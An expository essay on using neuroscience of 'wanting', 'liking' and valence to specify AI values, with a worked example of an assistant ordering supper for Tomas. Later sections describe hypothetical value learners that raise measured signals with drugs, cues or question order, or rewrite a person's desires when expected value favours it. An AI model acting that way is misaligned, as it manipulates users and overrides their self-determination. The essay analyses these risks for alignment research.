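*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities that it learns to reduce or increase, in order to specify more accurately what an AI system should do. Researchers would combine three methods: training artificial neural networks on particular tasks and comparing them with the brain, inferring rewards from behaviour, and comparing related species to see how their reward systems evolved. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposals they review are at a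 very early stage.

Inferring rewards from behaviour has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but the other two methods could rule out some explanations that behaviour alone cannot. A harder question is whether the brain's rewards are the person's values. If "liking" is the brain's early estimate of how good something is, as Dayan proposes, a reward function that scores sweetness highly might accurately describe how the brain learns and still be a poor guide to what someone should eat.

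Mineault and colleagues recommend finding the brain's beneficial properties and reproducing only those, since people are also biased and go to war. This is sensible, but deciding which properties are beneficial requires a view about what is good, and that view has to come from somewhere other than the brain data.

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, would give a value learner a head start by building in knowledge of human emotions. They suggest that human values may have three parts:

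- reward systems that all mammals share, which include play, grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care;
- human elaborations of these, such as family membership, storytelling and giving gifts;
- the results of people thinking about their values over several thousand years of culture.

The AI system would begin with this outline and refine it by observing people and talking to them. Because it would start with better guesses, it might need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

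"Seeking", the eagerness that makes an animal explore and look for rewards, is close to "wanting". The list seems reasonable as a starting point, but it doesn't tell the system what to do when its parts conflict. An unwilling addict, for example, has a strong urge from the first part of the list and a considered objection to it from the third, and someone still has to decide how much each should count.

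Another idea is that a person's values are the brain's learned estimates of future reward, the V in the equations for reward prediction error. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. If the human brain works the same way, its critic might assign value to food and to abstract things such as freedom. An AI system built on this pattern would be easier to correct, because its developers could adjust the critic instead of searching the whole system for its goals.

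Heroin is a problem for this idea. If someone who has never tried heroin took some, their critic would probably respond very strongly, but it would be odd to conclude that they value heroin now. A defender can reply that the critic also evaluates imagined consequences. When the person thinks about stealing to pay for the next dose, the critic's estimate becomes very low, which is partly why they stay away from the drug.

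This reply makes the critic's estimate depend on what the person has in mind. The estimate might be high when the person imagines the first ten minutes after a dose and low when they imagine the following year. Most people would trust the second estimate more, but they would be relying on their own view that the whole year matters.

### Feelings as values

Sotala defines values as concepts that carry a positive or negative feeling because people have come to associate them with rewards. The value learner he proposes would first identify what a particular person finds rewarding, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how the person would rank different outcomes.

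Sotala recognizes that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately. He focuses on "liking" because his intuition is that the things people truly value involve some "liking", whereas "wanting" without "liking" is closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture that needs more investigation. It is also a normative assumption, which he states openly.

The definition can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about the idea of being a drug user. But Sotala concedes that it doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. The feeling attached to a concept also differs from the core reaction that Berridge measures in rats. Someone may feel warmly about the idea of running a marathon but dislike nearly every mile, so a map of their concepts would not show how much they would enjoy the race.

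Worley, in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, argues that the brain constructs values from valence, which is how positive or negative a mental state is. In his model, different systems in the brain respond to a situation x with valence signals v₁, v₂ and so on. The brain combines them into one number:

P(x) = A(v₁(x), v₂(x), …)

Here A is the rule for combining the signals. Of two situations, a person prefers the one with the higher P. Worley then defines an AI system's alignment with the person by comparing the person's ranking of situations with the system's own. He thinks valence is observable in theory, so finding out what people value would become a problem for neuroscience instead of philosophy.

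*Valence & Normativity*, from a series of blog posts on valence, likewise argues that all desires, preferences and values are built out of valence. It adds that understanding valence would not be enough to understand everything about them.

Worley's account builds on work by Carruthers, but Carruthers thinks valence represents how good something is, so it can be mistaken, and a value learner should treat it as evidence. If Worley is right that values are made from valence, there is much less room for valence to be mistaken. A system that raised someone's valence with a drug would then seem to have improved their situation by their own values, unless the rule for combining the signals excluded the drug's effect.

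The main objection to Worley is that values belong to a higher level of description than the signals that produce decisions. For example, someone who values honesty shows it in a pattern of decisions over many years, including some that felt terrible at the time. A reading of their valence on the day they admitted a mistake might suggest that they valued honesty little. Perhaps everything people care about is computed somewhere in the brain, so a complete account of valence would include honesty too. But Alice's goal was also somewhere in her brain, and an observer still had to know how to interpret what she was computing.

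Researchers also disagree about what valence is. Worley's best guess, in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), is that valence comes from the brain's efforts to reduce prediction error. Jiang (2025) argues that prediction error isn't enough, and that the brain works out valence by judging what a situation means for the person, in light of their beliefs, goals and values. If Jiang is right, values are partly an input to valence, so defining values by valence would be circular.

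### Which supper does Tomas want?

A value learner could use several signals if no single one is enough. In *Acknowledging human preference types to support value learning* (2018), Nandi sorts preferences into liking, wanting and approving, and suggests a measure for each. The AI system would estimate liking from people's facial expressions, body language or answers to questionnaires, and infer wanting from their behaviour. It would ask them to score different situations to find out what they approve of. It would then put the three sets of scores on a common scale and combine them.

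Behaviour is a rough measure of "wanting", since habits and conscious plans also affect what people do. The larger problem is how to combine the scores. Suppose an AI assistant orders supper for a man called Tomas and has accurate scores out of ten for three foods. The last column shows how much he approves, on reflection, of eating each one.

| Supper | "Wanting" | "Liking" | Reflective endorsement |
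|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Ice cream | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Lentil soup | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Tomas "wants" the crisps most, "likes" the ice cream most and most approves of eating the soup. The assistant could compromise by using a weighted sum of the three measures, but the choice of weights determines which food scores highest.

| Weights ("wanting", "liking", endorsement) | Crisps | Ice cream | Lentil soup | Order |
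|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 | Crisps |
| Equal | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 | Ice cream |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.0 | Lentil soup |

Equal weights are no more neutral than the others. They count a point of "wanting" the same as a point of endorsement, and nothing in Tomas's brain establishes that the two are equal. Stretching one of the scales would change the result just as changing its weight would.

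Nandi describes a similar problem, in which Bob is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. He may see sugar and eat it, see it and resist, or never see it at all. Two of Nandi's three rules favour Bob seeing the sugar and eating it, while the third, which starts with the lowest of his three scores, favours his never seeing it. Nandi suggests asking people how they would like a system to combine their preferences. That seems better than letting a programmer choose the weights, but it makes a normative assumption, because it gives people's considered judgement authority over the other two measures.

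Suppose the assistant shows Tomas a photograph of a steaming bowl of soup, and his "wanting" for soup rises from 3 to 9, so that he now "wants" soup most. His "liking" and endorsement stay the same. Even with equal weights, the photograph moves soup ahead of ice cream. If the assistant had instead shown him the ice cream and raised his "wanting" for it to 10, he would have "wanted" ice cream most.

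Real cues may affect more than "wanting". A good photograph might also make Tomas expect to enjoy the soup more, or change his mind about whether he ought to eat it. But cues can increase "wanting" without changing the other two scores, and then a system that follows "wanting" can use cues to determine what Tomas will "want" before measuring it.

### Four policies for a value learner

An AI system could distort the signals it measures by raising them directly, for instance with a drug or an electrode, or by changing them through what it shows people. The table compares four policies a developer might choose.

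| Policy | If the system raises the signal directly | If the system changes what people see |
|---|---|---|
| Follow "wanting" | Fails | Fails |
| Follow "liking" | Fails | Resists some cues |
| Follow neither, and ask people | Resists, unless their judgement changes too | Vulnerable to how it asks |
| Treat both as evidence of something else | Resists if it allows for its own influence | Resists if it allows for its own influence |

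Following "wanting" is the most dangerous option. If a system that did this had controlled the laser in Warlow and colleagues' experiments, it would have counted rats' repeated returns to a rod that hurt them as a success. In people, it could get much the same result without surgery by sending a notification at the right moment. Armstrong and Mindermann give the everyday example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

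Following "liking" would avoid part of this problem, because many cues make people "want" something without making it more pleasant. But a system that could stimulate a hedonic hotspot could easily raise its score. It could also raise its score by delaying someone's lunch, since food tastes better to hungry people. What the system told people might also affect felt pleasure, if not the core reaction, because expecting something to be good can make the experience of it better, as Carruthers points out in a passage that Worley quotes.

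A developer might therefore ignore both signals and have the system ask people what they approve of. Raising Tomas's "wanting" or "liking" would then increase the system's reward only if it also changed his answers. But answers are a measured signal too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order can change how people describe their values. Sotala suspects that the order in which people think through moral dilemmas may affect their conclusions. A system rewarded for approval could learn to ask questions in whatever order gets the most approval.

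Ignoring both signals also has a cost, because some people, such as those with advanced dementia, can't say what they enjoy.

The fourth policy uses both signals as evidence of something further, such as what Tomas would approve of if he were well informed and no cue were influencing him. The system would then have to consider why a signal was strong. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new food is good for Tomas by this standard. Suppose also that he shows a strong "liking" reaction to 80 per cent of foods that are good for him and 40 per cent of those that aren't. If he reacts strongly to the new food, the chance that it is good rises to two thirds:

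(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If the system has given him a drug that makes him react strongly to everything, both percentages become 100, and the chance stays at 50 per cent. The system then learns nothing about the food from his reaction, so it has no reason to produce the reaction artificially. The system can treat "wanting" that follows one of its own photographs in the same way.

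This is the best of the four policies, but it requires an accurate account of how the system affects the signals. It also requires someone to specify the further target, because the brain data can't supply it. A bad choice would make the system very good at finding the wrong thing.

### Changing the person to fit the target

Even with a good target, the system might do better by changing Tomas than by serving him. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen when the system is slightly unsure whether new desires would count as a person's real values. Let ε be the probability it gives to that possibility. If it changes his desires, the value it expects is:

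ε × (value by his new desires) + (1 − ε) × (value by his old ones)

Suppose leaving Tomas alone is worth 10 by his present values. The system could instead make him want something very easy to supply, which would be worth 100 by his new desires and 8 by his old ones. If ε is only 0.05, the expected value of changing his desires is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8, or 12.6. That is more than 10, so the system would change them, even though it is 95 per cent sure that this would leave him worse off.

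Armstrong and Mindermann say an AI system overrides a person's values when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly. This definition separates informative from manipulative advertisements quite well. But it has no neutral starting point, so a system that merely failed to correct someone's ordinary mistakes would also count as overriding their values. If Tomas makes mistakes, a system that maximises his values would gain by taking control of his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination.

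Sotala suggests that the system check, before acting, whether the person would approve of the action given their values. If Tomas would object to having his brain rewritten, the system could not do it, however satisfied he would be afterwards.

The check works best against sudden changes. Sotala would also let a system nudge people toward values that are easier to satisfy, if their current values approved of the nudging. Tomas might agree to twenty small nudges, judging each by the values the previous one left him with, and end up with desires he would have rejected at the start. The system could judge every step by his original values, but then it would also resist changes he had made for good reasons of his own.

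### What researchers can measure in people

These proposals assume better measurements than anyone can make. The hotspots in rats are only about a millimetre across, and researchers found them by injecting drugs into the brain, which they cannot do to a healthy person.

Even with the exact location of a person's hotspots, an AI system could not determine from an ordinary brain scan whether activity there was "liking" or "wanting". PET scans can miss sizeable changes in brain chemistry, and a person may smile only to be polite.

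No routine measurement in people isolates core "liking". A system said to measure it would actually measure ratings, facial expressions or blood flow, each of which can change for other reasons. Cue-triggered "wanting" is somewhat easier to study through behaviour.

The underlying science may also be too unsettled for a value learner to rely on. Sarma and colleagues regard unreliable findings in biology and psychology as a key obstacle to their proposal, and have started collecting studies that researchers should repeat before anyone builds on them. The studies of opioids and pleasure in humans would be good ones to repeat first, because even careful trials have had mixed results.
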